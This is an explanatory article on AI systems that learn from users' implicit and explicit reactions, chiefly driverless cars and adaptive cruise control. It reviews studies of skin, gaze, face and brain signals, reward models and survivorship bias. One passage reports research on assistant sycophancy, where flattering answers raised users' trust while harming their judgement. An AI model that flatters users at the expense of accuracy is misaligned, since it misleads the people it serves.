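# Adaptive AI systems that learn from the reactions of the people they serve

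## How a system learns from the people it serves

Adaptive AI systems change their behaviour in response to the people who use them. Some of the feedback they learn from is deliberate, as when a user rates a film or picks a setting, but much of it is not. For example, a passenger in a driverless car may grip the seat when the car follows another vehicle closely, without meaning it as feedback. If sensors in the cabin register the movement, the software can treat it as evidence that the gap was too small and keep a larger one on the next trip. The company may also add the recording to the data it uses to train the software for all its other cars.

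Researchers have built parts of such a system. For *Using Smartbands, Pupillometry and Body Motion to Detect Discomfort in Automated Driving*, Beggiato, Hartwich and Krems (2018) put 40 people in a driving simulator. Their automated car approached a truck at 100 km/h while the truck travelled at 80 km/h, and the car started to brake only 9 metres behind it. During the approach, the participants pushed back into their seats and their pupils widened. The team wanted to find signs like these so that software could detect discomfort as it begins and adapt the driving. A human driver can notice discomfort by glancing in the mirror. In *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out that driverless cars remove the person who used to notice what passengers needed.

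Companies have also taken an interest. In the patent filing *Systems and Methods for Using Machine Learning to Determine Passenger Ride Experience*, a model rates the ride using cabin camera images of passengers' faces and postures, and the rating can affect how the vehicle drives. A patent filing shows what a company wanted to protect, but its cars may not work this way.

### The four steps of the loop

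Learning of this kind runs in a circle:

1. **The system acts.** The car settles 28 metres behind a van at 100 km/h.
2. **The person reacts.** The passenger grips the seat.
3. **The system infers a preference and updates.** The software takes the grip as a sign that this passenger wants more room, and it lengthens the gap for next time.
4. **The person changes.** After some weeks the longer gap feels normal to the passenger, and a gap that once went unnoticed now feels close.

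By the next trip, the software has changed, and the passenger has changed slightly too. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes the same loop on online platforms, where users' choices supply the training data, the trained system influences what users choose next, and those choices go into the next round of training.

A good deal hangs on step four. If people's wishes stayed fixed, each update would bring the system closer to a target that was there all along, and more data would simply mean better service. If the system's behaviour alters the wishes, the target moves, and a good match between person and system could mean that the system adapted, that the person did, or some of both. How much people really change is an empirical matter and varies from case to case. (Beggiato and colleagues saw almost no habituation over six close approaches spread across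 two months.)

Feedback in step two can be explicit or implicit. Explicit feedback is a rating, answer or setting that a person gives to tell the system something. Implicit feedback is what the system infers about a person's wishes from behaviour or bodily responses that the person did not give as a rating or instruction. Both appear in *Assessing Ride Quality For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sucan, Da and colleagues, 2020), a patent application from the driverless-taxi company Waymo. It proposes buttons with which a passenger grades discomfort from 1 to 4 during the ride, and a star rating at the end. It also proposes training a model on an implicit signal, whether the passenger later stopped taking rides.

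Some behaviour falls between the two. A driver who presses the accelerator while cruise control is on certainly means to tell the car to go faster now, but may not mean to teach it how to take that bend in future. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), who work at or with the carmaker Porsche, count such pedal presses as implicit feedback in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. Their software blends the driver's speed with its own planned speed for that stretch of road, and a driver who still dislikes the result can press the pedal again on the next drive.

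Step three is guesswork, however good the sensors are. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) draws on the known difficulty that many different sets of wishes would make the same observed behaviour the best choice, so behaviour alone cannot settle which set a person has. The passenger may have gripped the seat because of the van ahead, a lorry in the next lane or a bad message on the phone.

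Many developers train or select behaviour using a reward model, which predicts how well people will like it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers the type most common for language models, the Bradley–Terry model. It learns from pairs of texts in which a person has marked the better one, and it gives each text a score *r*. The predicted probability that people prefer text A to text B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Waymo's application describes a similar model for rides, which predicts a passenger's overall rating from the record of the trip. It also works on simulated trips, so engineers could grade a new version of the driving software before anyone had ridden in it.

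### Cruise control, recommenders and assistants

Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver has set and slows the car to keep a chosen gap when the vehicle ahead is slower. Engineers usually express the gap as a time headway, the number of seconds between the vehicle ahead passing a point and the car passing the same point. A headway of 1.5 seconds is about 42 metres at 100 km/h and 21 metres at 50 km/h. The driver still supervises and can correct the system with the pedals. A passenger in a driverless taxi has no pedals, which is one reason designers look to ratings and bodily signs instead.

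Recommender systems choose what to show people, such as the next video, a product or a route. They rarely need to ask people questions, because each click, purchase or pause over an article already records a choice. Pedreschi and colleagues think AI recommendations differ from a librarian's advice partly because platforms record both the suggestion and the person's response, and can retrain their systems with little human oversight.

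When a user of an AI assistant such as ChatGPT rephrases a question three times, they give implicit feedback that the earlier answers missed the point. Clicking the thumbs-down button gives explicit feedback, which can be used directly in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* reports that an April 2025 update of ChatGPT used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal.

### The user's two roles

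The passenger who grips the seat is a customer and also a source of training data, and the two roles pay differently.

Personalization means using one person's data to adjust how the system behaves for that person. If a car frightens a passenger and then keeps a longer gap on that passenger's later rides, the passenger benefits. Shared training means using one person's data to change the model that serves everyone. The passenger's ride is then one of a great many, and any improvement mostly benefits other riders and the company, which has a better service to sell. The passenger may even be worse off, because if most riders like brisk driving, the shared model could settle on a shorter gap than this passenger wants.

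However, the passenger's own first trip was tolerable because the system had already learned from strangers who winced at earlier versions, so shared training works somewhat like a common pool. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* goes further, saying that the content users share helps its models get better at those users' own problems as well as at general tasks. This is true, but one person's conversations are a tiny part of the training data, and that person's gains from shared training come almost entirely from other people's conversations.

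In their application, Sucan and colleagues propose a model that would search a trip for uncomfortable events if the passenger rated it two stars or fewer. Cars could then avoid those events for that passenger, and engineers could use the findings to change the software for everybody. To keep customers, a model would also estimate how likely each passenger is to stop using the service, and cars would avoid the events that had bothered those at risk of leaving. By that logic, the company has less reason to act when a passenger hates the ride but has no other way to get to work.

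It is technically possible to use people's data to personalize answers without also using it for training. In ChatGPT, the memory setting controls personalization, and a separate setting, "Improve the model for everyone", controls training. A user can keep the first on and turn the second off. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the training setting is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts.

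### Reaction, tolerance, preference and interest

A designer who uses a passenger's grip on the seat to set a car's headway (the time gap to the vehicle ahead) has to infer from a physical reaction what the passenger wants, or ought to have. It is easy to confuse four different things when making that inference. The table uses invented figures for an imaginary passenger whose car keeps a headway of 1.0 second at 100 km/h.

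| | What it means | First trip | After fifty trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction | What the person's body or behaviour does at that moment | Grips the seat | Goes on reading |
| Tolerance | The range of system behaviour the person accepts without objecting | Would complain below 1.0 s | Would complain below 0.7 s |
| Preference | What the person would choose if offered the choice | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
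| Interest | What is good for the person, whether or not they want it | Enough room to stop: 1.5 s on this road | 1.5 s |

Software that learned only from reactions would infer after fifty trips that 1.0 second suits this passenger, and it might try 0.8, even though the road is no safer than before. The passenger would still prefer 2.0, but no grip, complaint or cancelled booking would show it.

Real people show the same gaps. *Typology of Behavioral and Emotional Reactions to Uncomfortable Automated Driving Operations* describes a study in which 74 people answered emails in a simulated automated car as it approached a stationary truck uncomfortably fast. About 31% grabbed the wheel and braked at the last moment. Another 9% never looked up and showed no reaction at all. A system that interpreted their calm as approval would have been wrong, because they didn't know the manoeuvre was happening.

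A strong reaction can also mislead. Ittner, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2023), in *Development and evaluation of passenger assistance system concepts to reduce passenger discomfort*, note that a passenger's unease at close following can be a sound warning or a misjudgement, since the passenger cannot tell what the driver has seen. They also note that the distance a person finds comfortable may depend on what that person is used to. In their simulator study, also with 40 people, displays of the driver's attentiveness and of the safe distance each reduced passengers' discomfort across different headways. A designer can therefore reduce the reaction without changing the gap, which helps a passenger who misjudged the danger but leaves the danger in place if the passenger was right.

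People's behavior when they are in control is also an unreliable guide to their preferences. Schwager and colleagues review conflicting research on whether drivers want an assisted car to drive as they do; in some of the studies, all drivers wanted it to drive more defensively than they do. Luo and colleagues address part of this problem with software that estimates a passenger's travel preference and risk tolerance separately. However, their real examples came from questionnaires and interviews with 226 adults, and the two are much easier to distinguish from people's descriptions of themselves than from camera footage.

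Economists call the preferences that people's behaviour seems to show "revealed preferences". Gabriel doubts that these should be given much weight, because people choose things that harm them, and because people with few options learn to want less. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough to align a system with its users' values. Experiments with assistants already support the distinction between what users prefer and what is good for them. The review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarizes work on sycophancy that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Flattering answers made users trust and like the assistant more, but also made them less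 willing to take responsibility or make up after a quarrel.

Even so, it isn't obvious that a system should aim for a person's interest. Someone has to decide what that interest is, and a company that overrides its customers for their own good needs more than a hunch to justify it. For headway, much of the answer comes from physics, since speed, brakes and road surface largely determine how much room a car needs to stop. No comparable measurement exists for a person's reading or the advice they get about a friend.

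### What users may not know

Users of these systems are often unwitting, but in different ways. Some may not know that their reactions are recorded. Others may know about the recording without realizing what counts as data. For example, Waymo states in its August 2026 privacy policy that it records video inside the vehicle during trips, so an attentive rider knows about the camera but may not think of their posture as data.

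A person may know about the record without knowing that it trains a model. Waymo's policy allows the company to use riders' information to develop and improve its products. In 2025 the company said it was developing a privacy feature that would let riders opt out of data collection for machine-learning training, according to PYMNTS's *Waymo Denies Plan to Use Robotaxis’ Interior Cameras to Personalize Ads*. Opting out can also have unexpected exceptions. Under OpenAI's rules, the company may use a whole ChatGPT conversation for training if the user clicks thumbs-down on one answer, even if the user had already switched off training.

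People find it hardest to notice how a system has changed them. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people in which interacting with biased AI systems made participants' own judgements more biased. Participants were often unaware of how much the AI had influenced them. A privacy notice could tell people who read it about the other things they don't know, but it would do little to reveal this influence, since the company itself may not know in advance how its system will change a given person.

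### Consent, drift and feedback loops

The loop raises three questions. One is what people can meaningfully consent to when the data are reactions they did not choose to have, much of the benefit goes to others, and the effect on themselves is hard to foresee.

Preference drift is a change over time in what a person wants, whatever its cause, which might be age, a new baby or a near miss on the motorway. Induced shift is the part of that change caused by the system's own behaviour. How can anyone measure that part separately? And if a passenger in a self-driving car wants a different gap to the car ahead than they did last year, which preference should the car follow?

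After many rounds with many people, the feedback loop between a system and its users could settle on something that suits everyone, or it could amplify a small early error. It can also affect people who never signed up to use the system. Pedreschi and colleagues give the example of navigation services, whose directions make sense for each driver but can cause chaos when they send too many drivers down the same road.

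## What vehicles read from passengers' reactions

A model can learn from a passenger's reaction, such as a flinch, only after someone turns it into a label, a value attached to a stretch of recorded driving. The label might be "discomfort 3 out of 4 at this moment" or "this rider never came back". Signals differ in how much guesswork the labeling requires, from little for a rating to a great deal for a pulse.

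### Ratings and lost customers

The application that Sucan and colleagues filed for Waymo in 2018 describes two models. The first learns to list the events in a ride that would probably bother a passenger, and gives each a discomfort level between 0 and 1. Test riders label its training data by pressing the discomfort buttons. The system stores each press with the time and the surrounding driving data, including the path the software had planned, the positions of other road users, and the car's acceleration and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes). The model may consist of several smaller ones, for example one for swerving, one for coming too close to something, and one for driving too slowly, such as at 30 mph on a highway where everyone else is doing 55.

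The second model predicts the rating of the whole ride. It can use the first model's list of bad moments and their timing, since a jolt near the start or end may spoil a ride more than one in the middle. The inventors would train it on motion sickness as well as departures, and passengers could report motion sickness with similar buttons. The model then gives each ride three scores. In one example, a ride with 0.4 for motion sickness, 0.5 for the likelihood of leaving and only 0.3 for overall quality goes to staff for review.

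A customer's decision to leave the service can serve as a label. It doesn't require the customer to fill in anything, and few people quit a service just to make a point. But the customer may leave weeks after the ride that caused the decision, and nothing marks the moment that mattered. In the data, a rider who moved to another city also looks the same as one the car frightened. The model can only find patterns shared by the trips of many customers who left.

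The inventors also want to run both models in the car during the ride. If the first model predicts that a hard brake upset the passenger, the car could explain what happened and apologise, play upbeat music or connect the passenger to staff. This might well help, but it could also distort the labels. If the music raises the star rating, the second model may learn that hard braking does little harm, and engineers would have less reason to fix it.

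Waymo may not use any of this, and the methods it has described to riders are more ordinary. In 2020, Waymo said its staff read ratings, sent surveys and rode along with customers. As examples of the resulting changes, it gave clearer messages, such as those about where the car might pull over. According to Waymo's current help page, *Feedback*, riders can comment at any time, are asked for a rating after each trip and occasionally get questions on the in-car screen. All of that is explicit feedback. Near the end of the application, however, Sucan and colleagues add that cameras or skin sensors could also monitor the passenger to estimate discomfort.

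### Skin and heart

Fear, stress and mental effort activate the sweat glands, and sweat makes skin conduct electricity better. Two electrodes on the fingers can measure this change, which people cannot consciously control. According to *Perceived Comfort and Safety in Automated Driving based on Physiological Signals* (Scharringa, 2025), skin conductance rises briefly about three times a minute in a person at rest and about twenty times a minute in a highly aroused person.

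Around 2020, researchers at the University of Waterloo studied how 20 passengers in a real autonomous vehicle reacted to its driving style. Dillen's *Passenger Response to Driving Style in an Autonomous Vehicle* describes how the team varied the driving style over four kinds of event, recorded bodily responses, including skin response, heart rate and eye movements, and asked passengers to rate their comfort and anxiety. A vehicle ahead, especially a close one, raised all the bodily responses and made passengers react more strongly to brisk acceleration. Stops produced stronger responses than other events. Skin response was a statistically significant predictor of the passengers' ratings, which means that the two were related across the group by more than chance would explain. This doesn't show how often a car would be right about one passenger on one trip.

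In Scharringa's study, thirty-two people rode around a German test track in a car whose professional driver simulated the automation, driving two laps calmly and two aggressively. The passengers rated their comfort after each of five situations, such as a pedestrian at a crossing or a car cutting in. A neural network using only their skin conductance classified the driving as calm or aggressive with 88.6% accuracy.

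That is impressive but not very useful, because the car's instruments already record how it is driving. A designer wants to know how a particular passenger feels about a particular ride, and the signal for that was much weaker. When Scharringa compared only rides in the same style, the relation between skin conductance and the ratings largely disappeared. Even when tuned to each participant, the network matched the comfort rating on a five-point scale just 58% of the time. Accuracy rises to 88.5% if neighbouring ratings count as correct, but that test is lenient because most of the ratings were positive.

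Heart rate is also less suited than skin conductance to detecting a brief scare because it needs a longer recording, as van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*. Their simulator data show that a body sensor may add little. A model that predicted people's comfort from the car's acceleration alone came close enough to count as correct 62.9% of the time. Adding skin conductance raised this to 65.1%, while skin conductance alone reached 55.5%. The simulator repeated the same few manoeuvres, which favours the acceleration model, so skin conductance might contribute more on varied roads.

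People's bodies also react differently. In *Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals* (Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues, 2026), four drivers wore sensor wristbands while supervising a partly automated Toyota on public highways. Models then sorted the recordings into four levels of awareness, which is not the same as comfort. A model trained on one driver averaged 92.7% accuracy on that driver, while models trained on the other three averaged about 54%. The true gap is probably smaller, because the team cut the recordings into 30-second windows starting every 3 seconds and divided them at random, so the personal models' test data contained near copies of their training data. Still, a carmaker that wanted to interpret a new passenger's sweat would probably need explicit feedback from that passenger first, in the form of ratings.

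### Gaze and grip

If one signal is too vague, combining several might work better. Zheng, Akash and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Identification of Adaptive Driving Style Preference through Implicit Inputs*, an early study at Honda's research institute and San José State University. Thirty-six people supervised a simulated automated car as it drove through city junctions. They wore eye-tracking glasses, skin and heart sensors, and a glove that measured their grip. After each event, they said whether they wanted the car to drive more aggressively, more defensively or the same. The team extracted 89 measurements per event and had complete data for 932 answers from 28 people.

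The reactions showed some sensible patterns. People who wanted a more defensive car looked more at the road and at other cars, and had more frequent skin responses. Those who wanted a brisker car looked more at the sky and held the wheel more steadily.

The team's model predicted the answers of people it had not trained on with 76% accuracy, or 77% when it first estimated how much they trusted the car. However, 660 of the 932 answers were "stay the same", so always guessing that answer would have scored 71%. The model separated the three answers better than chance, which suggests that the signals hold some information. But accuracy fell most when Zheng and colleagues removed non-bodily inputs about the drive, such as how aggressive the car's current style was and whether the person had just taken over with the pedals.

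### Faces

A camera is less bothersome than electrodes, and a facial expression might reveal more than a pulse does, including which emotion a person feels. To test this, van Elburg and colleagues put 32 people in a moving simulator. The simulated car rounded a bend and braked for a stop sign in either a calm or a dynamic style, sometimes with a pedestrian crossing. The participants used a knob to rate their comfort from 0 to 10. Their comfort fell most when the car drove dynamically and a pedestrian crossed.

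The researchers then ran expression-recognition software on that worst case and got usable data from 24 people. Fifteen of them looked neutral throughout. Of the other nine, eight looked mainly happy, typically after the pedestrian had crossed, which may have been relief. Fear made up 0.19% of the emotion the software detected. The software is known to be weaker on fear than on most other emotions, but the team also checked the videos and found no obvious reaction that it had missed. People may have been calmer because they knew they were in a simulator. Even so, they were uncomfortable enough to turn the knob, and a camera would not have picked up that discomfort.

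A reward model trained on passengers' faces might mistakenly score a frightening approach to a pedestrian above a gentle one because the frightening one ended with them smiling.

The software also could not reliably read some participants' expressions, for reasons that included glasses, a lowered head and skin tone, so the team left those people out of the analysis. A company that used such software for shared training would leave similar riders out of decisions about how its cars drive.

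### Brain signals

Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, used people's brain responses to train a driving agent, though nobody has to wear electrodes once the training data exist. They recruited 32 people to drive in virtual reality and recorded their brain activity with scalp electrodes (electroencephalography, or EEG). In the main task, the car ahead braked at unpredictable moments. Surprising events like this produce a peak in the recording about 300 to 500 milliseconds later. The team analysed data from 20 of the participants and trained a network to predict from an image of the road whether a strong peak would follow. The network was right 82% of the time, on data where about half the cases had a strong peak.

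The agent then learned by trial and error in a simulator. At each moment its reward was roughly:

reward = bonus for a good following gap − predicted chance of a strong brain response − 100 if it crashed − 1 if it was almost stationary

The agent lost a little reward whenever it got into a scene that would have jolted a human driver, well before any crash. In the emergency-braking test, it averaged 79 out of 100 on a standard driving score, against 16 for plain reinforcement learning and 66 for an agent trained on three people's choices between pairs of video clips, which took them about ten hours in total. In a left-turn test, the averages were 57, 45 and 49, in the same order. Results varied widely between training runs (79 ± 31 against 66 ± 39 in the braking test), so the lead over the agent trained on video choices is uncertain.

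This method is a clever way to turn a reaction into a reward, but the reaction comes from a driver. In comparison sessions where software handled the pedals, as it always does in a driverless taxi, the participants' brain response to the same braking was much weaker. The peak in the brain response also reflects surprise and mental effort. Penalising it may well help an agent avoid collisions, but would not show whether a passenger wants a headway of 1.5 seconds or 2.

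### Inferring what the passenger intends

Luo and colleagues built their passenger-intent dataset from written accounts of whole trips, including what the passenger said, how they felt, how they were sitting and why they were travelling. The dataset has 1,120 real accounts and 1,120 variants in which OpenAI's GPT-4o changed a few details so that a different driving style would suit the passenger. A language model trained on these accounts first infers the passenger's goal, urgency, condition, travel preference and risk tolerance. It then picks a destination and an aggressive, standard or conservative driving style. On 240 real accounts that the team had held back from training, it chose the right style 85% of the time, judged by labels that the passengers had reviewed.

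The team added one kind of information at a time to see which kinds mattered. With only the passenger's words, the model got 51% of destinations and styles right. Adding descriptions of posture, gaze and other behaviour raised its score from 57.5% to 58.5%. The description of the scenario, which came last, raised it from 59% to 83%. The gains might have been different in another order, because the behaviour came after a description of the passenger's emotions that probably contained much of the same information.

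The scenario descriptions reveal a lot about the passengers, though. One states that a manager is riding with her partner and has severe motion sickness. No cabin sensor reports that directly, so a system in a real car would have to infer it from the kind of behaviour that added one point here. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the driving with human passengers. They also note that two people who both ask for aggressive driving may disagree about an acceptable following distance, so even a correct label doesn't determine what distance to keep.

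### Arousal without a cause

Van Elburg and colleagues point out that skin conductance, heart activity and pupil size each respond in much the same way to feeling unsafe, motion sickness and mental workload. These states call for different responses from the car. A frightened passenger may want more distance from the vehicle ahead, a nauseous one needs gentler braking and cornering, and one working on a difficult spreadsheet needs no change. Software that lengthened the following distance after every spike would help only the frightened passenger.

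Timing helps somewhat, since a spike just after a hard brake is probably a reaction to the braking. But events overlap, and people take time to make up their minds. Zheng and colleagues could not tell which event had changed a participant's preference, even though they had designed every event in the simulator. Matching spikes to driving events also means deciding in advance which events could be upsetting. If passing a cyclist at an approved distance is not one of them, a passenger's alarm at it might be mistaken for general nervousness.

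The simplest remedy is to ask passengers one question on the screen after a spike, such as "Were we too close?", which would separate fear from nausea better than another sensor could. However, the feedback would then be explicit, and passengers asked several times per trip would soon stop answering.

### Silence read as approval

When a passenger shows no reaction, the vehicle has nothing to ask about. In the scheme that Sucan and colleagues describe, a ride in which nobody presses a discomfort button leaves no record of how the passengers felt. A model learning to recognize discomfort also needs examples of comfortable driving, and the obvious place to find them is in the stretches without a button press. Many passengers will have been comfortable during those stretches, but others will have been asleep, on the phone or too polite to complain, or will have pressed the button last month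 and noticed no change. Paying passengers, unlike test riders, are not there to give feedback.

The simulator study of faces has two small examples of how a lack of response can mislead. Participants knew they had a big red emergency stop button within reach. Nobody pressed it or mentioned wanting to, even though their knob ratings showed clear discomfort. Two participants also seem to have turned the knob only at the very end of a run, or not at all. Van Elburg and colleagues suspected that they had misunderstood the task or forgotten about it, and discarded their ratings. In a commercial fleet, nobody would be watching closely enough to suspect a problem, and the system could easily record those two rides as comfortable.

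Repetition can make the problem worse. The participants met the same pedestrian twice, and of the nine whose faces showed a reaction the first time, only one reacted as strongly the second time. About half of the others reacted less, and the rest did not react at all. On camera, they would have seemed to be getting used to the manoeuvre, but their knob ratings showed about the same discomfort as before. The imaginary passenger likewise stopped gripping the seat but still preferred a headway of 2 seconds.

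### Riders who leave

Some riders permanently leave a service, so its cars can no longer learn from their reactions. Suppose 100 people use a driverless taxi service and 30 of them dislike how closely its cars follow other vehicles. Twenty of those 30 switch to another way of getting around, and the other 80 riders stay.

| | Riders | Dislike close following | Measured dislike |
|---|---|---|---|
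| First survey | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Second survey | 80 | 10 | 12.5% |

Measured dislike has fallen from 30% to 12.5%, although nobody changed their mind and the cars drive exactly as before. If a share *d* of riders dislikes something and a fraction *q* of them leaves while everyone else stays, the share who dislike it in the next survey will be *d*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *dq*). Here *d* is 0.3 and *q* is two thirds. The distortion arises because unhappy riders left at a higher rate than contented ones. If both groups had left at the same rate, the figure would still be 30%.

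A company that saw only the two percentages might conclude that its riders had grown used to close following. It might then shorten the gap a little more and lose the next most sensitive riders. Each time it did this, its scores could stay the same or improve.

People drop out of research data in a similar way. Zhuang and colleagues excluded 12 of their 32 participants, some because the virtual-reality headset made them sick and others because they did not engage enough with the driving. Excluding people who felt sick matters less for a model of surprise at sudden braking than it would for a study of ride comfort, where their reactions would be among the most important.

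The company can avoid the mistake by tracking individual riders. If it compares the 80 remaining riders' answers with their earlier ones, it will find that the number who dislike close following has stayed at 10. If it also keeps the last answers of the 20 who left, the total is still 30 out of 100. Treating departures as a training signal, as Sucan and colleagues propose, also helps because the lost riders then count as negative feedback. But the model still has to connect their leaving with the following distance rather than the fares. It would also learn nothing from the 10 unhappy riders who stayed, unless they pressed a button or gave a low rating.

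## How cruise control learns from driver interventions

A driver using cruise control can correct it on the spot, unlike a passenger in a driverless taxi. Pressing the accelerator shows where the driver was dissatisfied and that they wanted to go faster, which a racing pulse does not. Yet most attempts to personalize cruise control have used data on how people drive when it is switched off.

### Copying how people drive by hand

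The older method is to record someone's manual driving, work out their usual following distance and how hard they accelerate and brake, and make the cruise control do the same. In 2019 Hyundai announced such a system for its future cars. A front camera and radar collect data as the person drives, and a central computer works out how far they stay from the vehicle ahead, how quickly they accelerate, and how quickly they respond to changing conditions. All three can vary with the situation, so the car might follow closely in slow city traffic and keep a longer distance in the fast lane. Hyundai says the system can distinguish more than 10,000 driving patterns.

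Cars from Hyundai's sister brands Kia and Genesis now have the feature. *Based on driving style*, a page of a Kia owner's manual, says the system learns drivers' style only when they drive the vehicle. It probably ignores the stretches when cruise control sets the speed, which would keep it from learning from its own behaviour. But someone who uses cruise control on every motorway trip gives it little motorway driving to learn from.

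Kia's *Driver assistance guide* for the EV9 tells owners that the system may not adopt unsafe habits such as rapid acceleration, so the company decides which of a driver's habits the system learns. Kia's *Driving Style Settings* describes a screen that displays the learned style and lets the driver change each part of it by hand. Turning the feature off keeps the learned distance, acceleration and reaction speed instead of restoring the factory settings.

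### Whether people want to be driven as they drive

Copying a driver's style makes sense only if people like that style when a machine drives. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this on 15 students in a simple simulator. The students first drove through lane changes and junctions. At a later session they were passengers, and the car drove in an aggressive style, a defensive style, another student's style and their own, though they didn't know that one was theirs. The researchers had changed the scenery and smoothed out jerky steering in the recordings so that the students would not recognize their own driving.

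On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own. In each task, 80 to 93% of them preferred the style they believed was closest to theirs, but 46 to 67% were wrong about which one that was. They may have picked the style they liked and assumed it was theirs, since few people think of themselves as bad drivers.

The preference for caution was not universal. When a slowing car forced a lane change, several students had left even more room than the defensive car did. While watching a replay of this, one of them said the car had left more room than they probably would have.

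In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026), 14 people used a screen to adjust a simulated car's driving style as it drove them along a motorway. With their chosen settings, the car drove more slowly and smoothly than they had driven themselves, and kept longer headways. It also stayed closer to the middle of the lane, but they couldn't adjust lane position, so that difference probably came from the software. The software may also account for some of the smoothness.

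Other studies favour copying. Griesche, Nicolay and colleagues (2016), in *Should my car drive as I do?*, had people overtake by hand in a simulator and later experience several styles of automated overtaking. Most preferred their own style or a similar one, although everyone disliked styles that combined small safety margins with high acceleration. In 2021, Ma and Zhang, in *Drivers trust, acceptance, and takeover behaviors in fully automated vehicles*, used a questionnaire to select 16 aggressive and 16 defensive drivers, and gave each of them either an aggressive or a defensive simulated car. The figures are averages for groups of eight:

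| | Takeovers in the aggressive car | Takeovers in the defensive car |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive drivers | 2.00 | 2.75 |
| Defensive drivers | 3.00 | 1.00 |

The matched pairs did better, and trust and comfort followed the same pattern. But only the defensive drivers showed clear differences between the two cars. The aggressive drivers felt equally safe in both, so the study is good evidence against giving cautious people an aggressive car, but weaker evidence for giving aggressive people one.

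These findings conflict less than they seem to. A cautious driver who prefers a cautious car fits all of them. Ma and Zhang also sorted people into two broad types and left out moderate drivers, whereas Basu and colleagues compared each student's actual driving with the driving that student liked. Someone can prefer a car of their own broad type and still want it to drive somewhat more gently than they do. A system that copied their driving would then be too bold for them. More manual driving would not reveal the mistake, but corrections made while the system is driving could.

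### What drivers correct

Porsche sells a cruise control that also uses map data to slow the car for bends, roundabouts and lower speed limits. For *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) lent cars with this function to Porsche employees for a week of commuting. After each intervention, the drivers recorded a spoken note explaining why. The final data cover 17 drivers and 3,335 interventions, or one every 1.7 minutes.

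With each driver weighted equally, personal preference accounted for 53.7% of the interventions. Another 27.7% dealt with traffic that the function cannot handle, such as red lights and give-way junctions, and 12.3% corrected faulty map or sensor data. A further 2.3% were accidental, and the rest had other or unknown reasons. Only about 1% adjusted how the car followed other vehicles, not counting changes to the headway setting.

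Drivers most often wanted a different speed on straight roads, and in about 85% of those cases they drove above the legal limit. A car that learned from these drivers without restriction would learn to speed, which affects everyone else on the road.

The controls may also skew the record towards higher speeds. Pressing the accelerator overrides cruise control only until the driver lets go, but pressing the brake switches it off until the driver turns it on again. Drivers therefore have more reason to put up with a speed that is slightly too fast than one that is slightly too slow.

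A driver's inaction is harder to interpret. In *Learning from Shared-Control Overrides*, a project with Renault, Xu, Adouane and colleagues (2026) recorded one driver overtaking on a French motorway, first with cruise control and no pedals allowed, then by hand, then with cruise control and free use of the accelerator. For training, they kept the 88 overtakes by hand and the 52 in which the driver had pressed the accelerator. They excluded the overtakes the driver had left to cruise control, reasoning that passive acceptance does not show what acceleration the person wanted.

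That is more careful than reading silence as approval, but it also discards the times when the driver was content. Of the 52 interventions, 49 were moderate or strong accelerations, so the model's examples of gentle overtaking come almost entirely from manual driving. This raises the same doubt about whether people want to be driven the way they drive. The model's predictions followed the shape of the driver's own acceleration fairly well (a correlation of 0.80), but the team has not yet reported whether people like riding with it.

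### Porsche's algorithm, step by step

For their 2026 simulator study, Schwager and colleagues built a version of Porsche's function that learns from driver interventions. It learns for each location separately, because the team had found that drivers consistently correct the speed at a few particular bends but not at similar ones. For each route, it keeps a speed profile, which is the planned speed at every point along the road.

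Suppose the car slows to 70 km/h for a long bend. The driver presses the accelerator 200 metres into the route, reaches 80 km/h, and lets go at 260 metres. The software has a list of distances, *d*₀ to *d*ₙ, and the speed at each, *v*₀ to *v*ₙ. It then does the following:

1. It stretches the intervention backwards, because the driver noticed the problem before pressing the pedal. Each distance becomes *d*′ᵢ = *d*ᵢ − α(*d*ₙ − *d*ᵢ), with α = 0.5. The end stays at 260 metres and the start moves back by half the length of the intervention, to 170 metres. The start can move by at most three seconds of driving, and the software reduces α near sharp bends for safety.
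2. It aligns the speeds, so that the profile has no sudden jump where the stretched part begins. If *V* is the speed the car was really doing at the new starting point, the mismatch is Δ*v* = *V* − *v*₀, and each speed becomes *v*′ᵢ = *v*ᵢ + Δ*v* × (1 − (*d*′ᵢ − *d*′₀) / (*d*′ₙ − *d*′₀)). If the car was doing 74 km/h at 170 metres and 70 when the driver pressed the pedal, the software adds 4 km/h at the start, steadily less after that, and nothing at the end.
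3. It averages the result with its own plan: new speed = (planned speed + driver's adjusted speed) / 2. The designers do this because people who dislike what a car is doing tend to overcorrect.
4. It smooths the new profile with a Savitzky–Golay filter, which fits a short curve through neighbouring points. This becomes the plan for the next drive, and the process starts again.

Changes to the set speed skip these steps. If the driver adds 5 km/h with the lever, the software adopts the full change. If the driver does this shortly after a new speed limit begins, the software applies the change to the whole stretch with that limit.

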